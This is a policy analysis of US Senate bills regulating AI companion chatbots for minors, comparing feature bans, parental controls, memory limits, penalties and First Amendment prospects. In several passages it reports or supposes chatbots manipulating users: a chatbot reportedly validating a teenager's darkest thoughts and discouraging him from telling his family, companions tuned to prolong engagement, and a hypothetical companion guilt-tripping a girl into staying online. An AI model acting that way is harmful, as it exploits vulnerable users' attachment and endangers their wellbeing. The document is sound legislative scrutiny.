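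The other offence concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or other imminent violence. The committee's version dropped "encourages" and "promotes", which makes the crime harder to prove. Raine testified that ChatGPT validated his son's darkest thoughts over several months and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. A jury might call that inducement, but some of it fits "encouragement" better. OpenAI would presumably cite ChatGPT's referrals to help as evidence that it had not been reckless.

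### Penalties, enforcement and state law

A company that broke the rules on age checks, disclosures or the ban would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill does not specify whether violations are counted by account, conversation or day. If they are counted by account, 120 unverified users could cost Character.AI up to $30 million, about a year's revenue at its July 2025 rate. Courts could impose much less, but a small company's lawyers would have to plan for a penalty that large.

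Only the US Attorney General could seek those penalties. State attorneys general could sue for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, is therefore wrong to say that state officials would enforce the fines.

The substitute also deleted a clause that would have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas and compel testimony while investigating civil violations. Federal prosecutors could still use a grand jury to investigate the two crimes, and the government could demand documents once it had sued. But the government would have a harder time obtaining companies' training and test records early in a civil case.

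State laws would remain enforceable if they protected chatbot users at least as well as the federal act. A state could therefore add its own restrictions, for example on how companions treat adults. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that companies would face rules that vary from state to state. Supporters of stricter rules see the states' freedom to add restrictions as an advantage, and Torney had asked Congress to protect it.

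### The dispute over the bill's breadth

EFF's criticism has changed with the bill. It first argued that the original definitions could cover ChatGPT, search summaries and research tools. In the week of the committee vote, it warned that a homework helper could count as a companion if it told a student "good question". After the amendments, EFF acknowledged that Congress had narrowed the bill but still thought a customer-service bot might count if it responded sympathetically to a customer's frustration.

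The customer-service example is unconvincing for the reasons given above, but EFF's argument about incentives is stronger. A company unsure whether its chatbot is a companion can spend money on lawyers and age checks and risk large penalties if it gets the answer wrong, or it can block minors. Blocking them costs little if they bring in little revenue. Small developers in particular might block minors even when a court would have ruled in their favour.

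NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made broader claims in a letter to the committee a week before the vote. It called the bill a "wholesale ban on AI use for under-18's" (NetChoice, 2026), but even the introduced version banned minors only from companions, though it defined companions loosely. NetChoice warned that people might have to hand over personal information to use a fast-food or airline website with a chat feature. The amendments largely resolve that concern, because the amended bill would not require age verification for ordinary ordering and customer-service bots. NetChoice also observed that liability could depend on a chatbot's tone and perceived emotional connection. That observation still applies, and it matters for the First Amendment arguments against the bill.

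Hawley replies that the bill leaves most uses of chatbots alone. At the markup, he called it "very modest" and pointed out that companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. He added that he and his cosponsors could have gone much further. Blumenthal rejected the alternative, which he described as trusting companies to regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said, in remarks his office published in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

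Hawley is right about a chatbot that only helps with algebra, but his answer doesn't settle what happens when a student tells the same chatbot about his parents' divorce. The Attorney General could issue regulations to clarify the definition, but companies would face uncertainty until then. Congress could also delete the condition about emotional disclosures. The condition about affection would still cover a chatbot that told a teenager night after night that it was his friend, but a company whose chatbot gave sensible advice after a bad day would have a much better defence.

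A clearer definition would not satisfy critics who object to the ban itself. ITIF argues that the ban ignores differences in maturity between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and would prefer better parental controls and more transparency about what companions discuss with children. EFF gives the example of parents who want an isolated teenager to practise conversation with a chatbot. The bill would not let those parents give permission, even for a 17-year-old. Ruling out parental permission would make the ban simpler to enforce, but it would also take companions away from teenagers who show no sign of dependence on them.

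### What adults would still face

Once users proved they were adults, the bill would place almost no limits on how a companion kept them talking. A company could still train its model to prolong conversations, offer daily rewards and have a character beg the user not to leave. The disclosure rules would still apply, but they do not address these practices. The offence on self-harm and violence originally protected users of any age, but the amendments limited it to minors.

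The ban therefore doesn't answer Raine's objection about 20-year-olds. The strongest experimental evidence on engagement and attachment also comes from studies of adults. Congress may still have good reasons to start with children, who have less experience and less control over their impulses. But a companion that is too manipulative for a 17-year-old would become legal for that person at 18, with no change to its design.

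The GUARD Act would not regulate engagement optimisation in chatbots that fell outside the definition, so minors would also remain exposed to it there. A homework app with no persona could send them notifications, count their streaks and flatter them about their essays. Prinstein told the senators that the problem was functions such as notifications, and the programming that keeps young people engaged, rather than content.

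## How would the other Senate bills change chatbots for minors?

Four other Senate bills would let minors keep using chatbots but change how they work. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban certain features for everyone under 18. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents decide about most of the same features. The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on 5 August 2026. Neither would clearly stop a companion chatbot from making a 15-year-old feel guilty about saying good night. The SAFE KIDS Act and the CHAT Act 2.0 come closer, but the committee did not vote on them that day.

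The table includes the GUARD Act for comparison.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Features it bans or lets parents control | Who decides | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Known minors, on chatbots of most kinds | Bans rewards for use, badges, notifications, unprompted messages, typing bubbles and advertising; limits memory | Congress, though parents can extend memory | FTC and state attorneys general |
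| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Known minors, on services that are mainly chatbots | Rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages stay off unless a parent allows them; parents can adjust hours and memory | Parents | FTC; state attorneys general for the account and consent rules |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Anyone not shown to be an adult, on most chatbots | Bans advertising and some replies that foster dependence; parents can adjust hours, memory and single features | Congress and parents | FTC |
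| CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) | Minors, on tutoring, companion and therapy chatbots | Bans companions' memory of earlier conversations; requires break reminders; parents can monitor and limit use | Congress, though parents can add limits | FTC and state attorneys general |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Minors, on AI companions | Bans the companions themselves | Congress | US Attorney General; state attorneys general for injunctions |

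### The five features Markey would ban

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced his bill in March 2026 and rewrote it for the August vote. His substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, lists five features that "encourage compulsive use". A company that knows a user is a minor could not configure a chatbot to include any of them for that user:

1. Rewards or incentives based on how often, how long or how actively someone uses the chatbot
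2. Notifications and push alerts, except the required notice that the chatbot is AI
3. Badges and other visual awards for use
4. Messages that the chatbot generates without input from the user, in a clause that also mentions "solicitation of engagement"
5. Typing bubbles, "online" indicators and similar imitations of a human contact

Replika, Linky and Paradot would have to remove their daily rewards for minors, and probably their relationship levels too, because users earn the levels through activity. Linky could no longer send a 15-year-old dozens of suggestive notifications a day. But a character could still declare its love on the first evening, act jealous, or offer more intimacy to subscribers.

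Nobody has tested any of the five features separately to see whether it raises engagement, so the list rests on plausible reasoning. But it is easy to enforce, because an investigator could open a test account in a teenager's name and see within a day whether badges or notifications appear, without having to establish what the company intended.

The ban on notifications is also blunt because it would cover even alerts that minors request. If a student asked ChatGPT to remind her at seven to revise for biology, the bill would forbid the alert. In *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the committee, EFF objects that the bill would prevent teenagers from using push alerts.

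Markey's bill covers any chatbot that adapts its replies to the user and simulates "interpersonal interaction", whether or not it has a persona or expresses affection. It therefore avoids the hardest question under the GUARD Act, which is whether ChatGPT counts as a companion. Unlike the GUARD Act, it has no exemption for customer service, so an airline's chatbot might have to stop showing typing bubbles to a passenger the airline knows is 16.

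The bill would not require companies to check users' ages or collect more age information. A company would count as knowing that a user was a minor if it actually knew or the circumstances made that reasonably clear. A 15-year-old who entered a false birth date could therefore keep getting badges and notifications until something made it reasonably clear that she was a minor, such as repeated questions about ninth-grade homework.

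### A memory that lasts three days

Markey's substitute would also limit how long a chatbot could use what a minor had told it. To personalise a reply, a company could use only personal data from the current session. A session starts with the minor's first message and ends 12 hours after the minor's most recent message or three days after the session began, whichever comes first. Messages from the chatbot do not extend the session.

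Suppose a girl mentions her chemistry test to a companion at 5 p.m. on Monday. If she next writes at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, the session has expired, so the app may not give the model its note about the test. If she writes before bed, at breakfast and after school each day, no gap reaches 12 hours and the session lasts until 5 p.m. on Thursday. The companion could still ask about the test at lunchtime on Thursday, but not that evening.

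This means the companion would remember most about its most frequent users. A teenager who wanted it to remember her would have to write at least every 12 hours, which is similar to keeping up one of the streaks that the bill bans. The three-day limit keeps this problem small, but it also means that an attached teenager would regularly find that a favourite character had no memory of her. She could get round that by pasting in a summary of their history, because the app would then be collecting the information again.

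The rule limits time, not the number of messages. According to the bill's findings, safeguards get worse during long conversations, but a teenager who spent 13 hours a day on Character.AI could write thousands of messages before a session expired.

Parents could choose a longer period of inactivity or a longer session, up to 30 days in all. The company would first have to obtain verifiable parental consent and explain the risks. It could not preselect the longer period, require it as a condition of using the chatbot, or make it harder to cancel than to choose.

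### Advertising, profiling and training

The substitute bans all advertising to known minors on chatbots. It also bans recommendations that depend on payment, so an app could not take money from a manufacturer to have a character suggest its energy drink.

Companies could not use minors' personal data to train models. Chai trained a reward model on its users' chat logs. A company could not do this with the logs of users it knows are minors, but it could still train on adults' conversations and give the resulting model to a 15-year-old.

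The training ban has an exception for finding and reducing risks to users. EFF considers the exception too vague about what counts as harm and warns that it would lead companies to collect more information from young people. But companies need some data of this kind to find out whether a chatbot is making teenagers dependent.

The ban on profiling lacks the exception that the training ban has. The bill defines profiling as processing data to detect and classify a user's "personality and behavioral characteristics". Read literally, this could forbid a company from checking whether a particular 15-year-old was showing signs of compulsive use, even to help her stop. Adding the same exception would solve the problem.

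### What changed before and during the markup

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the version Markey introduced in March, gave the FTC a year to write rules banning the five features and to decide how long chatbots could use minors' data. The substitute puts the bans and time limits in the bill itself. It sets no start date, so unless a later amendment added one, companies would have to comply as soon as the bill became law. The drawback is that the FTC would no longer have to write rules that could clarify ambiguous wording.

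The substitute also requires fewer reminders that the chatbot is not human. The original bill required one every 30 minutes, while the substitute requires one at the start of each conversation and another when a user returns to it after 24 hours.

The substitute also narrows protection for whistleblowers. The original bill covered employees who raised a concern about a violation, while the substitute covers only those who report a violation, try to report one, or cooperate with an investigation. An engineer who told a manager that a new model seemed to be making teenagers dependent might therefore have no protection, even though outsiders seldom learn about such problems unless an employee speaks up.

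The substitute would have let parents sue companies over banned features or misuse of data and seek damages, including punitive damages. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy nonprofit that supports the bill, reports that the committee removed this right at the markup and weakened some other provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee's official results, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, list four adopted amendments but do not describe them. One came from Cruz, one from Ted Budd and two from Cynthia Lummis, all Republicans. Press reports explain Cruz's amendment, so one of the other three may have removed the right to sue.

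Without that right, a mother who found that an app was sending her son banned notifications could complain to the FTC or her state's attorney general, but she could not sue under the act. She would presumably keep any claim under state law, such as the product liability claims against Character.AI, because the substitute preserves state laws that protect users at least as well as the act does.

### Cruz and Cantwell on memory

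The 30-day limit on memory was the most divisive issue at the markup. Cruz, who chairs the committee, accepted a default period but wanted to let parents choose a longer one or opt out of automatic deletion. He argued that persistent memory could make chatbots more useful for tasks such as learning a language (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children.

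Markey also opposed the amendment. He said "extended, highly personalized interactions" could deepen a child's attachment and weaken safeguards, according to LaCasse in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*.

LaCasse reports that Cruz's amendment passed 15 to 13, along party lines. Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*, reports instead that the committee kept the 30-day limit. LaCasse is probably right, because the committee's results list the Cruz amendment as adopted. The committee then approved the whole bill by voice vote.

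Cruz's example is a good one, because a Spanish tutor would work poorly if it deleted its record of a student's verb mistakes every three days. But it is weaker as an argument about companions, which store a different sort of information. A parent could sensibly want a chatbot to store a child's mistakes with the subjunctive for a year and her quarrels with her best friend for only an evening. Neither Markey's limit nor the opt-out that Cruz described distinguishes between these kinds of information.

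The two trials that tested memory in adults give little support to Markey's claim about attachment. His point about safeguards does not depend on those results, because a chatbot can become less safe over a long conversation whether or not the user is attached to it.

### Family accounts under the CHATBOT Act

Cruz, Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, Cruz argued that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark" and that Congress could put them back in control.

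Under the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in April, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. A teenager aged 13 to 17 would need verifiable parental consent to open an account, and the company would have to offer the parent a family account at the same time.

Through a family account, a parent could:

- limit how much time the child spends with the chatbot
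- switch off rewards, badges, notifications, purchases and messages that do not respond to the child's input
- set how often a label reminds the child that the chatbot is AI
- choose how long, or for how many messages, the chatbot can use what the child has told it
- read all the child's conversations and use tools that analyse them "at scale"
- receive an alert if the child tries to get round the controls

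Every setting would start at its most protective option. That option is clear for notifications, which are either on or off, but less clear for time limits, because any limit above zero could be stricter. A company would presumably offer several limits and make the shortest one the default, even if that were four hours a day.

If a parent consented but did not open a family account, the company would have to keep the teenager's settings at the protective defaults. The parent could relax them only by opening a family account, which would also give the parent access to every conversation. A father who only wanted to allow study reminders would also get access to his daughter's chats, though he would not have to read them.

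The fixed defaults cover time, rewards, notifications, purchases, unprompted messages and labels, but not memory. As introduced, the bill does not limit what a chatbot could remember about a teenager whose parent consented without opening a family account.

The introduced bill also applies only to services that provide a chatbot as their "primary function". Character.AI and ChatGPT clearly qualify. Snapchat's My AI and Meta's characters on Instagram might not, because people use those apps mainly for messages, photos and videos. If they don't, a teenager who already has Snapchat or Instagram could switch from a regulated companion to an unregulated one without installing another app.

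Its advertising rule is weaker than Markey's. Companies could not use minors' personal data to target ads at them, but they could show an ad in response to a minor's latest message. For example, a boy who wrote that he couldn't sleep could see an ad for a mattress.

When the law took effect, a year after enactment, companies would have to close the account of any known teenager whose parent had not consented and delete the teenager's data. For 90 days, the teenager or a parent could ask for a copy of the data. The GUARD Act has no such rule.

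### What the August version added

The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the CHATBOT Act's original text with a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis and added two amendments from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. According to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the bill would still require family accounts, parental consent for teenagers and protective defaults. It would now also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide.

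Cruz told the committee that companies would also have to refer a suicidal minor to crisis services and, if the minor had a family account, notify the parents. Parents who had only consented to an account would apparently not get that warning.

The new duties respond to the deaths that parents described to the Senate. They cover the most dangerous conversations but not dependence, so a companion chatbot could comply with all of them and still keep a teenager talking until three in the morning.

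### The SAFE KIDS Act

Curtis and Schiff also unveiled a broader bill of their own on 23 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* would require companies to treat every user as a child unless they establish that the user is an adult. Companies would have to estimate users' ages or rely on information from an operating system or app store.

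Before offering a chatbot to minors, a company would have to assess its risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor would then test the chatbot's replies every year, using test accounts. This could show how a companion responds when a user says goodbye, which an inspection of its menus would miss, but it might not reveal behaviour that appears only after months of conversation with one user.

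The bill goes further than the others in listing replies that companies could not allow. These include replies "designed to promote isolation from family or friends", to make a child rely mainly on the chatbot for emotional support, or to discourage the child from taking breaks. A companion also could not ask a child to buy something to keep the relationship going.

Parents could control a chatbot's memory, limit how long and at what times of day their child uses it, and switch off individual features. They could see which chatbots their child used and for how long, but the bill would not require companies to show them the conversations. Only the FTC could enforce the bill, with penalties that include $1,000 per user for each failure to maintain a safeguard. If a company left one required safeguard off for 50,000 children, that penalty would come to $50 million.

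### The CHAT Act 2.0

Kim and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, announced their bill on 29 July (Office of Senator Husted, *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk lists it as S. 5154. The *CHAT Act 2.0* (U.S. Senate, 2026) classes tutoring, companion and therapy chatbots all as "companion chatbots" but sets different rules for each.

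Minors could use a therapy chatbot only under the supervision of a licensed professional. A companion intended for friendship or emotional interaction would have to remind them every hour that it is not human and suggest a break at least every 90 minutes. It could not remember earlier conversations with them except as needed to comply with the act. Tutoring chatbots would have no such limit on memory, which would address Cruz's language-learning example. But a chatbot counts as a tutor under the bill only if it is incapable of offering companionship, so a tutor built on a general language model may not qualify.

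The bill also has the most direct provision on dependence, which would require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from "creating emotional dependency" or simulating a romantic relationship with a minor. But the bill probably wouldn't cover ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used, because its definition is limited to chatbots that exist mainly for education, companionship or therapy.

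News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would require age verification. The bill's text requires something weaker, an "age assurance" that includes the user's age and date of birth. It does not specify any proof, so a teenager might pass by entering a false date.

### A companion that won't say good night

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her AI companion at midnight that she has to sleep. It replies, "So you're leaving me alone again. I thought tonight mattered to you." She feels guilty and stays for another half hour.

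The Youth AI Privacy Act might prohibit that reply, depending on how a court reads one clause. The clause bans "generation of an output absent a user-initiated input" and continues "or any form of solicitation of engagement from a user".

On a broad reading, this bans unprompted messages and, separately, any attempt to solicit engagement. The character's reply is plainly an attempt to keep her talking, so the company could not configure the chatbot to write it. On a narrow reading, the word "absent" applies to everything after it, so the chatbot could not write anything unless the user had typed something or asked for a response in another way. The girl typed that she was going to sleep, so the reply would be legal.

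The bill's findings support the narrow reading. They list "unprompted AI chatbot responses" as a problem but do not mention pleas to stay or questions at the end of messages. The broad reading would also have strange results, since it could stop a maths tutor from asking whether a student wanted to try another problem.

On the other hand, courts usually try to give every phrase in a law some effect. Under the narrow reading, the final words add very little, because a user who asks for a response has nearly always given the chatbot an input. "Any form of" also sounds like part of a prohibition. The narrow reading seems somewhat more likely to me, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of it.

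Even under the broad reading, the bill might not cover these pleas. It prohibits companies from configuring a chatbot to include a banned feature, and Character.AI could reply that it never configured its chatbot to plead. The model might have learned to do so in training, or another user might have written a clingy character. Congress could settle both questions by adding a sixth item to the list for replies that pressure a minor to stay after she says she is leaving, and by applying that item to what the chatbot does, regardless of what the company intended.

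The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, does not cover the character's reply. A parent could switch off messages that do not respond to the child's input, but this one does. The committee's descriptions of the August version do not mention goodbyes or emotional pressure either. A daily time limit would still help by ending the conversation when her time ran out, however much the character pleaded. Her parents might also find the exchange in the chat record the next day.

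The SAFE KIDS Act describes the reply best, since it bans output "designed to discourage taking breaks". But that phrase appears in a list of outputs that would lead a child to believe she was talking to a human. A company could argue that the ban did not apply because its character had repeatedly told the child that it was AI. This argument is not very strong, because the same list includes product advertising, which has nothing to do with seeming human. The sponsors probably meant to ban everything on the list.

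That bill also prohibits companies from knowingly or negligently using any "user interface design, feature, or technique" that interferes with a reasonable child's autonomy or choice. Making a child feel guilty for going to bed is arguably such a technique, although a company would object that a line of dialogue is not part of the interface.

Under the CHAT Act 2.0, regulators would have to connect the reply to emotional dependency. One plea at midnight would hardly show that the company had failed to take reasonable measures, but months of nightly pleas might. The farewell experiments did not measure dependence, so they would help regulators only a little. The bill's ban on memory would make this reply less likely, since the companion would have no record that she had also left the night before. If she had been chatting for 90 minutes, a pop-up suggesting a break might appear beside the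 plea to stay.

The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. The ban would not cover a chatbot outside the act's definition of a companion, even if it sent a minor the same messages.

### Should Congress ban features or let parents choose?

Markey's bill and the CHATBOT Act deal with nearly the same features. The difference is whether a parent can turn them back on.

The case for letting parents choose is that children differ, and parents know things about their children that Congress cannot. Notifications might help a 17-year-old keep track of university applications but draw a 13-year-old back to her companion every evening. One objection is that many parents are too busy to use the controls or, like Charbel Habib, not worried enough. The CHATBOT Act deals with this better than OpenAI's current optional controls, because the teenager gets no account if parents never respond,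 and the strict settings stay on if they consent and do nothing more.

The greater risk is that parents will relax the settings without understanding what the settings do. A teenager attached to a companion has a strong reason to keep asking for looser settings, and a tired parent may see no harm in badges or a longer memory. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody, so a parent may well decide without knowing about the attachment. A ban protects children regardless of what their parents would allow.

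A mother who could read her son's full conversations might discover that his companion begs him not to leave. But if he knew she could read everything, he might stop confiding in the chatbot, including about things he is not ready to tell her, or move to an app that did not know his age. EFF calls the family account a "highly invasive model" and objects that it would monitor an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old in much the same way. The SAFE KIDS Act takes a less intrusive approach by showing parents the name of each chatbot and the time spent on it. Parents would see that their son had talked to one character until two in the morning, but they would not see why he had done so.

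EFF opposes both bills. It wants families who like such accounts to choose services that offer them, and notes that a 17-year-old does not need a parent's permission to borrow a library book. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, also prefers existing tools. In *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026), CCIA objects that the bills would replace parents' discretion with "prescriptive federal mandates". This criticism fits Markey's feature bans better than it fits the CHATBOT Act, which requires companies to offer controls but leaves most of the choices to parents.

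Some features suit parental choice better than others. Parents could easily have good reasons to allow study reminders or a tutor's long-term memory. They are much less likely to have a good reason to let a character punish a child for going to bed, and no parent would need a switch for that.

Both bills would also fund or order research that could inform the choice. Markey's substitute authorises $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for research on how technology affects children, and adds chatbots to the technologies covered. It would also add questions about chatbots to national health surveys, including the main federal survey of risky behaviour among teenagers. Those questions could finally provide representative figures on dependence, but the bill's list of topics does not include failed attempts to stop.

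The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would have the National Science Foundation study how chatbots affect minors' relationships and how common sycophancy is. The deadlines need correcting, because the foundation would have two years to carry out the study but only one to report its findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have two years after the law took effect to report on how many parents had opened family accounts and how well each control worked.

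## Would these rules survive the First Amendment, and what would they cost users?

A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI would be the easiest part of the Senate bills to defend in court, while the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for everyone under 18 would be among the hardest. Rulings on age checks, parental consent and limits on notifications are harder to predict because judges disagree about similar rules for social media. Under the rules that courts upheld, users would still lose some privacy, and some teenagers would lose help they value.

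### How courts test a law that burdens speech

The First Amendment protects minors' speech, though less fully than adults'. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains the main legal tests.

A law that targets speech because of its topic or message is content-based and usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, which it seldom can. A law that burdens speech regardless of its topic or message is content-neutral and faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

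A town's ban on posters that criticise the mayor is content-based. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, because it applies equally to a sermon and a football chant. A rule that bookshops must have fire exits does not regulate expression, so neither test applies.

Whether a rule about an app's design avoids strict scrutiny, as lawmakers often hope, depends on the feature it regulates. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered two California rules. The first would hide "like" counts from minors by default, and the court applied strict scrutiny because the rule restricted one particular kind of information. The second would make minors' accounts private by default. Because that rule applied whatever a post was about, the court used intermediate scrutiny and found it likely constitutional.

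In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone knows how it affects different services. A broad early challenge to a chatbot law could therefore fail even if the law is unconstitutional for some chatbots, and companies would then have to sue again over their own products.

### Are a chatbot's replies speech?

In the Garcia case, Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she let Character Technologies invoke its users' First Amendment rights. A ban could therefore burden speech even if the chatbot itself has no rights, since users write to it and want to read its replies.

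The best precedent for the companies is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world. An AI companion that plays a vampire prince does much the same, although no person wrote its lines.

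A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warns that if the First Amendment didn't protect chatbot output, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. That is a good reason to expect courts to give the output some protection, but it doesn't mean that every rule about companions must fail.

A ruling on social media feeds gives supporters of regulation their best argument. In August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block a California law that requires parental consent before platforms show minors personalised feeds (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Meta, for example, ranks posts partly by the estimated probability that a user will like or comment on them. Davila called such a feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", and held that the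 companies had not shown that their feeds expressed anything. He was also not persuaded that choosing to maximise engagement was expressive.

Chai's method of choosing whichever reply was most likely to keep a user chatting is very similar. By Davila's reasoning, a law against selecting replies that way might not restrict Chai's expression. But a chatbot writes new sentences rather than arranging existing posts as a feed does, so a law forbidding particular sentences would be much harder to describe as a rule about ranking.

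Calvert (2026) argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that the decision harms platforms' speech rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. EPIC (2026), which filed a brief supporting California, replies that adding engagement-maximising features was a harmful business choice unrelated to content. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that the companies were asking an appeals court in September to block the law.

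### What courts have done with similar laws

No court appears to have ruled yet on a law written for companion chatbots. The nearest case from 2026 is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech grounds. xAI has appealed.

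More rulings are likely soon. State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Legis1, summarising congressional research, reports that most state chatbot laws take effect from 2027.

For now, the best guides are court decisions about pornography sites, app stores and social media. Most are preliminary, meaning a judge has estimated who will probably win. The table relies mainly on the Congressional Research Service. The Nebraska ruling comes from MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026), the date of the Virginia ruling from Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, and the app-store ruling from The Texas Tribune.

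| State law | What it requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, pornography sites | Age verification | Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 |
| Florida, social media with "addictive features" | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court let the state enforce it during the appeal, November 2025 |
| Ohio, social media | Parental consent | Appeals court rejected a broad challenge, June 2026 |
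| Mississippi, social media | Parental consent | Supreme Court let the state enforce it during the appeal, August 2025 |
| Nebraska, social media | Age verification, parental consent and a monitoring dashboard for parents | Judge blocked all but the dashboard, June 2026 |
| Virginia, social media | One hour a day unless a parent changes the limit | Judge blocked it, February 2026 |
| Texas, app stores | Age verification and parental consent | Judge blocked it, December 2025 |
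| California, social media | Parental consent for personalised feeds | Judge refused to block it, August 2026 |
| California, social media | No notifications to minors at night or during school | Judge blocked it, 2024 |
| Colorado, social media | Notices to minors about health effects | Judge blocked it, November 2025 |

### The ban on companions for minors

ITIF argues that the GUARD Act's ban is not content-neutral and restricts so much speech that it is unlikely to survive. The bill's definition supports that view, because whether a chatbot counts as a companion can depend on whether it keeps expressing affection.

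Supporters could answer with the Florida ruling. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, found that state's law likely content-neutral because it defined social media by "a form of expression, not a subject matter". Supporters could say the same of a simulated relationship, since the ban would cover a companion that talked only about football. But affection is also a message, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny if a character could escape the definition by no longer writing "I missed you".

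The government would then have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Opposing lawyers could point to the other Senate bills, which would remove particular features, limit memory or let parents set the rules. The government would also have trouble because nobody knows what share of teenagers are dependent on companions, and the ban would cover those who show no sign of dependence. A federal judge in Arkansas objected to a social media law partly because it would have censored speech for everyone to protect "particularly susceptible users".

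The ban might not survive intermediate scrutiny either. The Eleventh Circuit stressed that Florida's law did not restrict anyone over 15 and that younger children could still see social media content without an account. The GUARD Act covers 17-year-olds, makes no exception for parental permission and leaves minors no lawful way to use a companion. A law that banned companions for children under 14 and required parental consent at 14 and 15 would be closer to what the court accepted.

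The America First Policy Institute, which defends child-safety laws, argues that the government may restrict a digital product if it may restrict the equivalent product offline, and that this principle extends well beyond obscenity. The principle works for an online shop selling alcohol, but a companion's conversation is closer to a novel or a video game, which the government generally can't keep from minors just because it thinks the content is bad for them.

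Since 1968, the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep minors from material that is obscene for them. The GUARD Act's offence on sexually explicit chats is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than its general ban, at least where the material meets that legal standard.

### Compulsory age checks

Supporters of age checks rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case about Texas's age-check law for pornography sites. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law covered only speech obscene for minors, and the Court considered the burden on adults incidental. It upheld the law partly because Texas had chosen established methods of checking age.

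Most conversations with companions are not obscene, even for a 12-year-old. *Paxton* would therefore help defend age checks on a sexual role-play app, but it offers much weaker support for checking the age of everyone who wants to talk to Replika about their day. The judge who blocked Texas's app-store law compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door. That case was unresolved in August 2026, when CCIA announced that it would argue before the Fifth Circuit over whether Texas could enforce the law in the meantime.

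The GUARD Act's age checks exist to enforce its ban, so courts would probably uphold or strike down both together. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, written before the committee vote, and Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* both criticize the original requirement to check the age of every chatbot user. Supporters have a better argument about burden under the narrower version, but companion users would still have to prove their age before having a lawful conversation.

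### Parental consent for teenagers

The CHATBOT Act's consent rule is somewhat more likely than the ban to survive a First Amendment challenge, because parents can allow access. Its coverage, as introduced, also depends on whether a service mainly provides a chatbot, not on what the chatbot writes, which makes intermediate scrutiny more likely.

On the other hand, it covers much more ordinary speech. A 17-year-old would need permission to use ChatGPT to learn about the French Revolution, religion or contraception. A trial judge who blocked a similar Mississippi law objected that it required minors to get parental consent for all social media content, whether or not that content could harm them.

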